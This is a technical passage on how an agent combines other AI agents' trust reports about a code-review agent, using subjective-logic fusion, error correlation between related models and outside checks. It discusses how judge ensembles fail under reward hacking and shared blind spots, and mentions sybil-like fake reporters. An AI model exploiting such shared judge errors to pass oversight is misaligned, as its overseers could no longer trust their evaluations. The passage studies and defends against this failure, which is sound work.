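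*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) proves that if every judge makes the same error, the judges' scores alone cannot reveal it. Suppose nine agents all estimate X's success rate at 0.9. X may really succeed 90 per cent of the time, or it may succeed 70 per cent of the time while every agent overrates it by 0.2. The scores, and the differences between them, are the same in both cases. O therefore cannot use the uncertainty in the fused opinion or a measure of conflict to tell which case it is in, and needs outside evidence about X.

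The shared error does more damage when O uses the scores to choose among many agents, because O will tend to choose one that the reporters overrate. Suppose 20 candidates are equally good, and each reporter's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. O would overestimate the top-rated candidate by about 0.06 on average with nine independent reporters, and by about 0.13 if the nine reporters' errors had a correlation of 0.391. Afrin and Shihab show that the worst-case error grows without limit as the number of candidates increases, but only slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

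### Combining related reports

The 2006 rule of Jøsang and colleagues for partly dependent opinions mixes averaging and cumulative fusion. Its extra parameter is a dependence factor λ, the fraction of each reporter's evidence that it shares with the other. O averages the shared parts, λr, and adds the separate parts, (1 − λ)r. Two equal reports therefore provide

λr + 2(1 − λ)r = (2 − λ)r

units of favourable evidence. With λ = 0.5, the reports from B and C give 7.7 units and a projected probability of 0.90, between the 0.86 from averaging and the 0.92 from cumulative fusion.

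The rule suits observers who watched overlapping events and know the overlap. A common training origin doesn't provide a value for λ. For two reporters, O could match the effective number by setting λ = 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.56 when ρ is 0.391. But the same value overcounts larger groups. If nine reporters all shared 56 per cent of their evidence and the rest was separate, they would count as 4.5 reporters, about twice the 2.18 that the correlation implies. For more than two reporters, O should scale the evidence by the effective number directly.

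If O knows which agents are related, it can group them by origin:

1. Ask each reporter for its base model, its version and any teacher model, and put all the agents that won't answer into one group.
2. Add up the observations within each group, then discount the total once by O's trust in the group.
3. Combine the groups with cumulative fusion.

The members of a group watched different reviews, but a shared weakness could make all their reports unreliable, so discounting once is better than averaging. O would treat 20 fake agents behind B the same way. The table shows the result of each method for the nine reports, assuming O's trust in every group is (0.8, 0, 0.2).

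| Method | b | u | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative fusion of all nine | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Three groups of three, each discounted once | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Effective number of 2.18 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| One group of nine, discounted once | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Averaging | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.86 |

The result for three groups is still too confident if the groups' errors overlap. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. With a correlation of 0.34, the three groups would count as only 1.8 independent groups, and the projected probability would drop to 0.93.

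Choosing models from different families can also matter less than choosing accurate ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave 15 models the same true and false claims and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

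Their formula explains why. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose B and C each approve 20 per cent of bad reviewers. With ρ = 0.36, 9.8 per cent of bad reviewers are approved by both agents. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing each agent's error rate to 15 per cent lowers it to 6.8 per cent. O would therefore gain little by replacing B with a less accurate agent merely because it came from a different company.

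O could also group agents by how they behave. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much compressing two models' answers together reduced the file size, correcting for length and the mix of characters. Models whose answers shared less structure were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. Groups of five models selected for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers or cooperation from developers, so O could use it when agents don't disclose their origins. However, the relationship is modest, and Tieman and Markou did not test agents that use tools or report on each other.

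If O can't identify groups, it can set a floor on the uncertainty of the opinion it fuses from other AI agents' reports. Suppose O found that unanimous reports were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, as Kohli's unanimous verdicts were. The fused opinion's projected probability should then not exceed 0.909, which with a base rate of 0.5 requires a floor of about 0.18. The floor of 0.01 that guards against dogmatic opinions is separate and applies to each report. O's own checks of X should still be able to bring the uncertainty below the 0.18 floor, or O could never become confident in any agent.

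### Checks of a different kind

Doubling the number of reporters by adding nine more of the same sort would raise the effective number from 2.18 to 2.35 and add 0.9 units of evidence. O would learn more from one trial review that it verifies with a reliable test, which adds a full unit. Trials with planted race conditions would expose the weakness that B and C share with X.

Different types of AI models may still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), models designed for making decisions made many of the same errors as language models when grading work against written criteria. This may be because the models had similar training, because they all read the criteria too literally, or because the human graders followed unwritten conventions.

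The outside check also has errors, which O can easily mistake for errors by the agents. If O compares nine agents with one human engineer who underrates X, all nine will seem to overrate X. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside checks can separate the reporters' common error from the checks' own errors, provided those errors are unrelated. They suggest combining an exact test with a judge that took no part in the original scoring, because two similar language models would probably share errors.

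O can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models accepted in their written answers were false, and the test could prove that at least 11 per cent were. O could similarly ask B and C, in separate conversations, whether X's review missed a bug and whether it found every bug. The method can't detect an error if both agents are consistently wrong, as B and C would be if neither could see race conditions.

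### What related agents reveal about X

A shared origin can also help O judge X when O has little evidence about it. Suppose O has tested four other review agents that run on X's base model, and together they got 90 of 100 reviews right. O can then use a base rate of 0.9 for X instead of 0.5, much as it can use a developer's history for a new version of an agent. This would raise the projected probability of B's discounted report from 0.86 to 0.97. If the four agents had got only 60 reviews right, the base rate would be 0.6 and the projected probability would be 0.89.

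How much weight the base rate should get depends on how much related agents differ. Subjective logic normally gives it the weight of two observations. With a base rate of 0.9, this assumes that the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the standard deviation were only 0.05, the base rate should get the weight of 35 observations. But O would then be slow to notice that X was an exception. After X failed three times in a row, O's estimate for X would still be 0.83, compared with 0.36 under the normal weight. O would also need long records to justify the higher weight, because with 25 reviews per agent, chance alone would give the observed success rates a standard deviation of about 0.06.

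Related agents may not resemble each other much more than unrelated ones do. Chen found average error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between families on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. The prompts and tools that developers add can also make two agents on the same model perform very differently. The other agents' specific weaknesses may be more useful to O than their overall scores. If the other four agents missed race conditions, O should test X on race conditions first.

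O can also pool its records of related reporters. If nine reporters rely on the same judgement and O has confirmed eight reports from each, all 72 reports are evidence about that judgement. O would then discount their reports as one group, using a trust of (0.97, 0, 0.03) instead of (0.8, 0, 0.2). This works only if the reports concerned 72 different agents. If all nine had reported on the same eight agents, O would have confirmed the shared judgement in only eight cases.

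All these records need to come from tests that don't depend on the same base model. If B and C had graded the four related agents, they would have overlooked the same race conditions again, and O would have started with a high base rate for the agents whose mistakes its reporters can't see.
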